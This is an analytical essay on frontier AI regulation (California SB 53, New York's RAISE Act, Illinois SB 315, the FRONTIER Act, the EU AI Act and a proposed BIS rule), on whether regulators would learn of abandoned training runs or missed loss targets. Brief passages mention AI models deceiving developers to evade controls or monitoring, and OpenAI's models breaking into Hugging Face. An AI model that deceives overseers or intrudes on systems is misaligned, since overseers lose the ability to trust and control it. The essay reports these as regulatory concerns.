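Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the engrossed bill, the auditor can see any material reasonably necessary for the work, which might include records of a stopped run. But the auditor's job is to report whether the company has followed its framework and met its other transparency duties. If a company followed all its safety rules and stopped a run because the model was disappointing, the auditor would have no reason to mention the run.

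### Internal use and safety incidents

California requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office. New York and Illinois impose the same duty, but developers there need the state agency's agreement to use a different schedule.

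This is the only regular report on unreleased models that any of the three laws requires. A shelved model could appear in it if employees were using that model for research or programming. A model from an abandoned run normally would not appear, because nobody would be using it. Engineers test checkpoints during a run, but it is unclear whether this counts as "internal use", because none of the laws defines the term.

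The wording also ties the duty to assessments, so a company has nothing to summarise for a model it has not assessed. The company could still be breaking the law, because its framework must explain how it assesses the risks of internal use, and it must follow that framework.

Developers send these summaries confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publicly disclose risk assessments of internally used models, but lawmakers removed that requirement to meet opponents' objections, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In the same round of changes, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

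The legislature said it kept the assessments secret because they might contain information that could threaten public safety. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) followed California in exempting the summaries from the state's freedom-of-information law, and Illinois did the same. Public safety is a sound reason to withhold a description of how a model might help someone make a weapon, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that a company has an unreleased model. The exemptions nevertheless cover the whole document.

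Frontier developers of any size must also report "critical safety incidents". Most of these involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This could happen late in training, after the run has passed 10^26 operations. If the developer stopped the run as a result, it would have to report the incident but not that it had stopped the run.

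| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Due when a run begins | Nothing about the run | Company's disclosure statement, if not already filed | Company's disclosure statement, if not already filed |
| Due at release | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
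| Internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary, normally every three months |
| Incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the penalties and dates in the Illinois law as signed in July 2026. In all three states, the penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and the attorney general must sue to collect them. Even the highest penalty is small compared with the roughly $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate a run of 10^26 operations costs. But a company that wanted to hide a run would seldom need to risk a penalty, because it could usually stay silent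 legally.

### The California bill that put duties before training

A year before SB 53, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied earlier in a model's development. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send one to the attorney general.

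An abandoned run could have left some evidence, because the developer would have filed the protocol before anyone knew how the run would turn out. That evidence would have been weak, since the protocol was a plan for preventing harm rather than a record of the run, and the bill did not require a closing report for a run that failed. A developer that reused an existing protocol might have given no new sign that it was starting another run.

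Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size without considering whether people would use them in risky settings. He was objecting to which models the bill regulated, not to when a developer's duties would begin. He then convened the experts who wrote the California report on frontier AI, and a year after the veto he signed the resulting bill, SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The Assembly committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach very light-touch.

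*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that under SB 53, California trusts companies to design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. The purpose is to give lawmakers better evidence about danger before they decide on stricter rules. The legislature did not ask for a count of failed training runs, though one would provide evidence about how predictable AI progress is.

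Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must review who the law covers and recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Answers to both questions would help anyone designing a start notice, but the review does not address what companies must report.

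### Federal action in 2026

The 2023 order required companies to report planned training runs. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, instead provides for voluntary government access to models before release. Officials might learn a great deal about a model this way, but only if the developer offers it, and a developer would have little reason to offer a model it had abandoned. Outsiders know little about how the reviews work. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a nonprofit group has sued for records of what the group calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

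In Congress, the main proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who challenged Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo over the 2023 order's reporting rules, introduced it in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much of California's wording and would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to receive the reports. It divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the one below:

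| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Public report at release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Published framework, yearly audit, registration, and summaries of internal-use risks every three months |
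| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The spending test would cover some companies that the state laws miss, though a laboratory with no revenue would still fall outside the upper tiers. The register has the same weakness as New York's. A large developer would have to file a statement to develop a frontier model, but the statement would cover only its owners, offices and contacts, not the training run. The penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day, ten times the penalty in New York or Illinois.

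The bill has another gap because its definition of a foundation model covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and a frontier model must be a foundation model. A developer could argue that a model it abandoned during training was never available or used, much as a developer in Europe could argue that such a model never reached the market. A shelved model that employees use would be harder to exclude, since the bill explicitly requires reports on internal use.

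Its definition of a safety incident is broader than California's. Losing control of a frontier model would count even if nobody was hurt, and so would the theft of its weights. A break-in like the one OpenAI's models carried out at Hugging Face would therefore be more likely to qualify. If it did, OpenAI would have to report the break-in to officials, but not that it had then paused some of its training.

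The outside bodies that assess very large developers would have the best chance of finding out about an abandoned run, because they could ask for unredacted records and speak to staff. They would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months on whether the company was adequately controlling catastrophic risks. They might describe a run that the company stopped for safety reasons, but would have less reason to describe one it stopped because the model was weak.

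The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. This power seems to call for a notice when development begins, but developers would not have to give the Secretary one. Officials would depend on incident reports, the internal-use summaries and the outside assessors, who would have 72 hours to refer such a risk to the Secretary.

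The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Other proposals cover related subjects. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that developers report how they use AI to develop AI. These reports would describe work inside a company before any release, so they would come closer to covering training runs than transparency reports do. But a company could report how much of its research AI does without listing the training runs it had started or stopped. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has also proposed a framework on catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

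In April 2024, four senators led by the Republican Mitt Romney published the clearest federal proposal for a start notice, a framework under which developers of frontier models would notify an oversight body before starting a training run. Congress did not enact it, and Romney left the Senate in January 2025.

### Would federal law override the states?

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

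It is less certain whether a state could then require start notices. A legislature could present a register of runs as a record of industrial activity unrelated to catastrophic risk. Courts might reject this, especially if the state used the same threshold and definitions as its safety law. New York's power to add reporting requirements would be at risk for the same reason. The bill could therefore leave the country without a federal start notice and make it harder for any state to introduce one.

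Another House draft would have more directly affected state requirements to report the start of a training run. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal to stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. A law requiring such reports is plainly about development. A state could more easily defend a reporting duty that begins when a model is released.

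Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws want to spare companies a different set of rules in every state. Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a single "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant" ones and told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with that standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states were still passing AI laws six months later, the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported.

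The complaint about conflicting rules is not very strong against these three laws, which are so similar that a company could write nearly the same documents for all of them. It would be stronger if several states each required their own start notice, with different dates and different ways of counting computation. A federal notice would solve that problem, but the FRONTIER Act does not contain one. Overriding the states early would also limit what federal lawmakers can learn from them. Singer and colleagues argue that California's experience can provide evidence of what works, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

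### Can a state compel a company to disclose?

Even without an override, a court could weaken these laws. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from some laws that force them to speak, and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes that courts can scrutinize requirements to publish information about AI systems on this ground.

The leading case concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes a suit to block the law by xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot. The company argues that the law forces it to speak and violates the Fifth Amendment's protection of property by taking its trade secrets.

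A district court refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continues, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains why the appeal matters for SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. xAI also claims that California is discriminating against it because of its views. If the court accepted this, it would have to apply a much stricter test. If the judges applied that test and struck down AB 2013 in a broad ruling, few disclosure laws of any kind would be safe.

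California replies that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in giving the public information, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) reports that a legal advocacy group and 28 scholars and civil society organisations have urged the court to uphold it. The state can also cite a line of cases going back to the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, in which judges have been lenient towards laws that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell.

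Under that distinction, a start notice should be easier to defend than much of what the state laws now require, because the date of a run and its planned training compute are facts. A summary of catastrophic risks involves predictions and opinions, and a company may sincerely disagree with the state about whether the risks exist. A start notice sent only to a regulator would also not require the company to tell the public anything. But *Zauderer* concerned advertising, and a company that has only begun a run is not yet offering a product from it, so a court might not apply the lenient test.

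The Ninth Circuit recently drew a comparable line in a climate reporting case. It let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked a requirement to report climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A run's training compute resembles a company's own emissions because both are quantities a company can measure from its records. But the court also blocked reports of indirect emissions, which are quantities too, though harder to measure. A state's start notice would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it asked only for what the developer itself plans and measures.

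The trade-secret argument could be harder to answer. A competitor that learned a run's date and size might work out when to expect a new model and how much the developer was spending on it. A state could reduce this problem by keeping the notice confidential or delaying publication until the information had lost most of its commercial value.

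## Would a regulator learn of an abandoned run or a missed target?

Under current law, only the European Commission might learn that a company had abandoned a large training run, and it would probably not learn why. A missed target is even harder to detect, because no law requires every developer to state beforehand how well it expects a model to perform.

To compare the rules, suppose an American company decides on 1 March to train a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and sell it in the United States and Europe. Its cluster of 100,000 H100 chips performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. The run begins on 1 May, but the model is weaker than the engineers expected. They cannot find the fault, and the managers stop the run after a fifth of the planned computation.

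| Time since the start | Operations | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10^25 | Run passes the EU threshold |
| 17 days (18 May) | 6 × 10^25 | Company stops the run |
| 29 days | 10^26 | Run would have passed the US threshold |
| 87 days (late July) | 3 × 10^26 | Planned end |

### A run that stops after 17 days

The rule the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024 never took effect, but it would have given officials the clearest view of this run. The company would have listed the run in its 15 April notice, which would have covered plans up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions, and if it had sent them on 20 April, the answers would have been due on 20 May, two days after the run stopped. If the company had answered on 10 May, it would have described a run that was still going.

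The next notice was due on 15 July. If the company had no other large run or cluster to report, the legal text required only an "affirmation of no applicable activities". A company that had stopped its run could honestly affirm this, because it had no run under way. The introduction to the rule in the Federal Register instead describes the filing as a statement that the company has no "additions, updates, or changes" to report, which a company that had stopped a run could not honestly make.

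An official would therefore have seen the run in April and found it missing in July, with no reason given. Since the run should have lasted until late July, the official might have guessed that it ended early, but only if they knew the cluster's speed. The rule's separate duty to report large clusters would not have revealed that speed, because this cluster's theoretical maximum of 9.89 × 10^19 operations a second is about 1 per cent below the threshold. BIS could still have asked about the speed in April.

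The disappearance would have been harder to notice if the company had planned a second attempt for September. The July notice would have listed that attempt, and an official could have mistaken it for a postponement of the original run. A reference number for each run would have prevented this, but BIS did not propose one.

In the EU, the notice would be due by 15 March, or by 14 May if the company waited until just before the run to make its estimate, so the Commission would have it before the run stopped. If a court rejected the Commission's reading and decided that the duty begins only with release, the Commission would receive no notice of a run abandoned before release.

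The company would not have to notify the European Commission again when it stopped work on the model. The Commission's text of Article 52 requires the notification to show that the model meets the condition for systemic risk, but contains no procedure for reporting that a developer has dropped the model. A model abandoned in May would look the same to the Commission in December as one the company was still improving. The lack of a Model Report would hint that the company had dropped the model, but a delayed launch would also explain it. Under the proposed US rule, officials would at least have known by July that the run was no longer under way.

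Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. A company could reasonably argue that the existence of an unreleased model is confidential, so the list is unlikely to reveal an abandoned run.

California would receive no report, because SB 53 does not require one when a run begins and the unfinished model is too small to count as a frontier model. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53's whistleblower clause covers staff responsible for the risk of safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. It would not protect an employee who revealed only that a run had produced a disappointing model.

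The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill introduced in July 2026, would add little. It omits SB 53's reference to the computation a company "intends to use", so a newcomer that stopped at 6 × 10^25 operations could argue that it never became a frontier developer. Even if it did become one, and also met the bill's tests for revenue and spending, the House text would give it 90 days to register, and the full run would have taken only 87 days. The government would then publish the company's name on a list of registered developers, with no information about its runs.

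Officials might learn more from the very largest developers, which would have to admit outside assessors. The bill would require the developer and the assessor to keep the material supporting each assessment for at least five years and show it to the government on request. An official who already suspected that a run had failed could request this material, but the assessors might never have examined a run that posed no catastrophic risk.

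### A finished model that the company never releases

Now suppose the run goes to plan and the company finishes the model in late July, but then decides that offering it to customers would cost too much.

The proposed US rule would have revealed this shelved model more clearly than the abandoned run. The company would have reported the run again on 15 July because it was still under way. BIS's questions had to cover who owned and held the weights of any dual-use foundation model, how the company protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests. If BIS had sent them on 1 August, the company would have had to describe the finished model by the end of the month, and officials could then have watched for a release. But the rule defined a dual-use model partly by its ability to perform dangerous tasks, so a company that considered its model harmless might have left it out of the answers.

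The Commission would again have a notice and no Model Report. It would not know whether the model was finished unless officials asked or the company used the model in a way that counts as placing it on the market.

In California, the model could appear in the company's confidential summaries if employees used it. If it is stored but never used, the state may never learn of it. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap.

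机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that a chart Anthropic published in December 2026 included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. The three may be awaiting launch, so it is too early to call them shelved.

US regulators may have had no right to hear about the three internal models. 机器之心 also reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, many of them far fewer. If the internal models also took fewer than 10^26, California would not count them as frontier models, and the state's summaries could leave them out.

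### What a developer could state as its target

A regulator can recognise a missed target only if the developer has recorded the target. The most practical target for a pre-training run is the model's final loss, which measures its error in predicting text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token when predicting it, so a lower loss means better predictions.

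Developers already predict this figure. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described forecasting the model's final loss from smaller runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It made the forecast shortly after the large run started, without using any of that run's results. A developer working this way could file the forecast soon after its start notice.

Suppose that a developer's trial runs fit this curve, where L is the loss and C is the training compute:

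L = 1.7 + 0.30 × (C/10^25)^−0.05

The 1.7 is the part of the error that no amount of computation would remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest shrinks as the run gets larger, by about 11 per cent for every tenfold increase in computation. These numbers are invented, but they show how an engineer gets from trial runs to a target:

| Run | Training compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | 10^21 | 2.175 |
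| Trial | 10^22 | 2.124 |
| Trial | 10^23 | 2.078 |
| Large run, predicted | 10^26 | 1.967 |
| Planned run in the example, predicted | 3 × 10^26 | 1.953 |

If a run of 10^26 operations ends with a loss of 1.985 instead of the predicted 1.967, the difference is less than 1 per cent, but on this curve the developer should have reached 1.985 with 2.8 × 10^25 operations. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the company has paid $70 million for a result that should have cost about $20 million. The overspend would be larger if the planned run of 3 × 10^26 operations finished at 1.967, a loss the company had expected to reach with a third of the computation.

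Because the curve is so flat, the developer would also have to state the forecast's margin of error. If the margin were 0.005 in either direction, the forecast of 1.967 would cover the losses the curve predicts for anything from 7.1 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The loss of 1.985 would still clearly be a miss, but a loss of 1.970 would fall within the margin.

None of the four sets of rules requires every developer to submit such a forecast. BIS could have asked for one under its proposed rule, which let it add topics to its questions but did not require it to ask about targets. The EU guidelines invite forecasts only from developers seeking an exception from the systemic-risk rules. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to describe thresholds in their safety frameworks, but these mark the point at which a model's abilities could become dangerous, so a model can fail as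 a product and still pass the safety test by staying below them.

A company that released the disappointing model could therefore comply with every rule and still describe it as a success. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how a large developer follows its framework. The FRONTIER Act would forbid knowingly false statements in a transparency report about the subjects the report must cover, but those subjects do not include predicted performance.

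### Would loss work as a shared measure?

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures that developers normally keep secret. Their discussion was about limits on how capable AI models should become, but much of it also applies to targets in a register.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers be compared by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.967 gives a perplexity of about 7.1, which means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called more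 broadly for limits on superintelligence.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. That supports using it as a target. Kaplan also saw three drawbacks to it as the basis for a limit, which 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) summarises:

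- Loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pre-training.
- A developer could change its training methods so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable, and so avoid the limit at almost no cost.
- A limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

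A register that recorded only loss would also miss gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技. A developer could hit its loss target and still end up with a disappointing product, or miss the target and recover during later training. A register would therefore need a second target for the finished model, such as predicted scores on named tests. Kaplan likewise wants developers to track overall capability after training, alongside loss.

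A company filing a target would be tempted to submit a pessimistic forecast so that the target is easier to meet, whereas a company trying to stay within a limit wants its actual loss to look worse than it is. A regulator could make a pessimistic forecast harder to pass off by requiring the results of the trial runs along with it and fitting the curve itself. The company could still leave out trial runs, but it would have to do so before it knew how the large run would end.

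On the day of Pachocki's proposal, Davidmanheim (2026) raised a further objection on the LessWrong forum, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. The post noted that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. For example, if two models make the same total error of 2,000 on a passage, one that divides it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 2.0 per token, while one that divides it into 1,250 has a loss of 1.6, although it predicts the passage no better. Measuring the error per character would avoid this. The objection is serious for a limit that applies to every company, but much less so for a register, which would compare each developer's result with its own forecast. The developer would only have to use the same text and the same way of splitting it for both.

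Regulators could not replace the developer's forecast with one of their own based on past models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR. The logarithm of perplexity on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. An official who extended the old trend by a year would have been wrong by about 0.13, more than seven times the shortfall in the example above, and could have mistaken a bad run for a very good one.

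Trade secrecy looks like a smaller obstacle after this exchange. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. If OpenAI can publish such figures, at least some developers could probably send theirs to a regulator safely in confidence. Filing a forecast before a run is more sensitive, because competitors would learn what is coming if it leaked.

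The published curves are still voluntary disclosures. Cotra and colleagues plot OpenAI's models by release date, so an abandoned run would not appear on the chart, and a curve of final losses does not show what the company had predicted for each model. Pachocki's limits might produce the missing forecasts as a by-product. A developer that had promised not to cross a certain loss would need to predict, before starting a large run, whether the run would cross it. The developer would then have a forecast on file, but nothing would yet oblige it to show anyone.

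### The rules compared

Medicine's experience suggested four elements of a useful register. For the invented company, the rules provide them as follows:

| | Start notice | Stated target | Closing report | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed US rule (2024, never in force) | Yes, before the run | No, unless BIS asked | No, but the run disappears from later notices | None |
| EU duty | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Only from a developer seeking an exception | No | List of systemic-risk models, minus confidential information |
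| SB 53 | No | No | No, but a shelved model in internal use may appear in a confidential summary | Safety frameworks, and reports on released models |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No | No | No, with the same partial exception as SB 53 | As SB 53, plus audit summaries and a list of developers |

A closing report in the EU, where the Commission already expects a notice at the start of a run, would be the biggest improvement for the least effort. It would say in one line whether the developer had finished, paused or stopped the run, which would let the Commission tell an abandoned run from a shelved model. To reveal a missed target, the developer would also have to file a forecast before the run and the result after it.

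Meta's Behemoth model is one of two reported cases that fit this pattern. Meta announced it in April 2025 while still training it, then postponed the release amid press reports that engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta's figures of 288 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion tokens imply roughly 5 × 10^25 operations, so of these four sets of rules, only the EU's would cover such a model today, if Meta intended it for Europe. The Commission would be notified of the model but not told why it was delayed. The public learned of the trouble only because Meta had announced the model early and insiders had talked to journalists.

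OpenAI's Orion, released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, may have missed its target. Even if all four sets of rules had applied, officials would have received at most a start notice and reports on the released model, without OpenAI's forecast. The figures that came out in late 2026 show that GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, but not whether it met that forecast.

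## How much training goes unreported, and can a report be checked?

AI developers spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than the final training runs of released models. Much of the money pays for experiments too small to report under any of the rules compared above. A regulator could check the large runs that developers report against other records, such as cluster capacity and cloud companies' bills, but these are better evidence of how much a developer could have trained than of what it did train.

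### Where the computing budget goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About a tenth of this paid for the final training runs behind models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments, generating training data, basic research and any models that OpenAI trained but never released.

Epoch AI reached this split by subtraction. Journalists had reported on OpenAI documents from September 2024 that listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research spending in 2024 at $2 billion. It then estimated the cost of each released model's final run and counted the rest of the spending as other R&D. The total is approximate because the documents included projections for the last months of the year. Nobody outside the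 company can tell how much of the remainder went to abandoned runs.

Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern there:

| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
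| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares measure money, not operations. Chips do less useful work per hour in experiments than in final runs, because they wait between jobs and some jobs crash. If experiments got half as much work out of each chip-hour as final runs did, final runs would account for about 18 per cent of OpenAI's operations instead of 10.

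An abandoned run could easily go unnoticed in the remainder. Renting the chips for 10^26 operations on the cluster in the earlier example would cost about $125 million, or 2.5 per cent of OpenAI's R&D computing budget for 2024.

The share spent on final runs may have fallen since then. GPT-5's final run used less computation than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's projected spending on R&D computing rose to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, but Epoch AI gives only this total, which covers all computing, including serving customers.

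### How many models pass the thresholds

No public list shows how many models exceed the thresholds today. The most careful count, by Epoch AI, has no entries later than mid-2025:

| Threshold | Models identified by mid-2025 | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations (EU) | 33, and another 22 that might exceed it | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 operations (US) | 2 | About 30 by the start of 2027 |

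The two models above 10^26 are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate because their developers disclosed too little.

The projection for 10^25 comes from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, and the one for 10^26 comes from Epoch AI, which extended past trends. The 10^26 projection may prove too high, since Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Such forecasts are very uncertain. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), projected how many models would pass 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026, with confidence intervals that ran from 25 models to 2,007. They wrote it as outside experts for the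 European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

Epoch AI searched for publicly disclosed models, so its count is also subject to selective disclosure. Meta's unreleased Behemoth is on the list, at 5.2 × 10^25 operations, only because Meta announced it during training. If another company had quietly abandoned a model of the same size, Epoch AI could not have included it.

### Failures too small to report

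Developers run experiments partly to catch bad designs before using much computation on them. Suppose a company plans a run of 10^26 operations and first tests the design at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24. The third test goes badly, so the company drops the design and has no large run to report. The tests used about 1 per cent of the computation planned for the large run, and the biggest was a tenth of the EU threshold.

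Notices before training would not catch this failure either, because a project that ends during such experiments would stop before the notice is due. Erben and colleagues place these experiments two to six weeks before training begins. They recommend that developers notify the Commission slightly later, when they commit the chips, because developers can reliably estimate training compute by then.

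A register of large runs would therefore mostly record failures that small experiments did not predict. OpenAI's Arrakis failed this way after its design had worked in early tests. These failures are especially useful to outsiders because they show where scaling laws stop being reliable. But the register would omit projects that looked so poor in testing that nobody started a large run. If several developers gave up on the same idea at that stage, the register would show only a longer gap between runs.

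Requiring a report on every experiment would not be a good remedy. A developer could run a hundred experiments of 10^24 operations with the computation needed for one run of 10^26, and many of them will disappoint for reasons that don't matter outside the company. It would be more practical for a developer to report each year how much computation it used for experiments and how many exceeded, say, 10^24 operations, without describing any of them.

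### When a small run matters more than a large one

A training run's size is also becoming a poorer guide to its importance. The clearest example is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to produce "reasoning" models, such as o1 and o3, that work through a problem before answering. In its cost estimate, Epoch AI assumes that this extra training took between 1 and 30 per cent of the computation used to train the underlying model, which it presumes was GPT-4o or its smaller version. It puts GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the extra training might have taken between about 4 × 10^23 and 1.1 × 10^25. The upper figure is barely above the EU threshold, yet o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o.

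Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently, since the model must generate many answers before it can learn from them. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed in this phase. At 10 per cent, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would perform about 7.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. A reinforcement learning run could therefore occupy the whole cluster for three months and fail, and still not reach 10^26 operations by itself.

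Distillation also lets a developer benefit from computation that somebody else paid for. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. If so, MiniMax's own training compute understates the computation that went into its models.

Erben and colleagues concluded that compute thresholds would no longer work as a preventive tool if developers kept improving old models with later training that uses little compute, instead of starting larger runs. They saw no sign of this shift in 2025. GPT-5 is at least a partial sign, because its final run was smaller than its predecessor's, but Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with the next flagship model.

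Better algorithms have a similar effect, since they let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Erben and colleagues would nevertheless raise the threshold over time to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because regulators have limited staff and training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. Raising it makes sense for safety assessments, which take a lot of expert time, but would remove many runs from a register. If the EU threshold rose 4.5-fold a year from 10^25, a run the size of Behemoth's would fall below it after about 13 months. A legislature could avoid this by setting a lower threshold for start notices, which officials can process quickly, than for safety duties.

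Any threshold also gives some developers a reason to avoid crossing it.

### What a regulator could compare

A developer might understate the size of a run or fail to declare the run at all. Erben and colleagues discuss checks for both, mainly with models on the EU market in mind. Some of these checks are much less useful when the developer has abandoned the run:

| Source | What it can show | Use for an abandoned run |
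|---|---|---|
| Developer's estimates from its hardware and from the model's design | Whether the reported figure is plausible | Only if the developer declared the run |
| Electricity use | Roughly how long the chips were working | Shows activity but not its purpose |
| Cloud company's records | How many connected chips a customer used, and for how long | Could reveal a long, undeclared job |
| Map of large clusters | Who could carry out a large run | Shows capacity only |
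| Model's test scores | Approximate training compute | None, unless someone can test the model |
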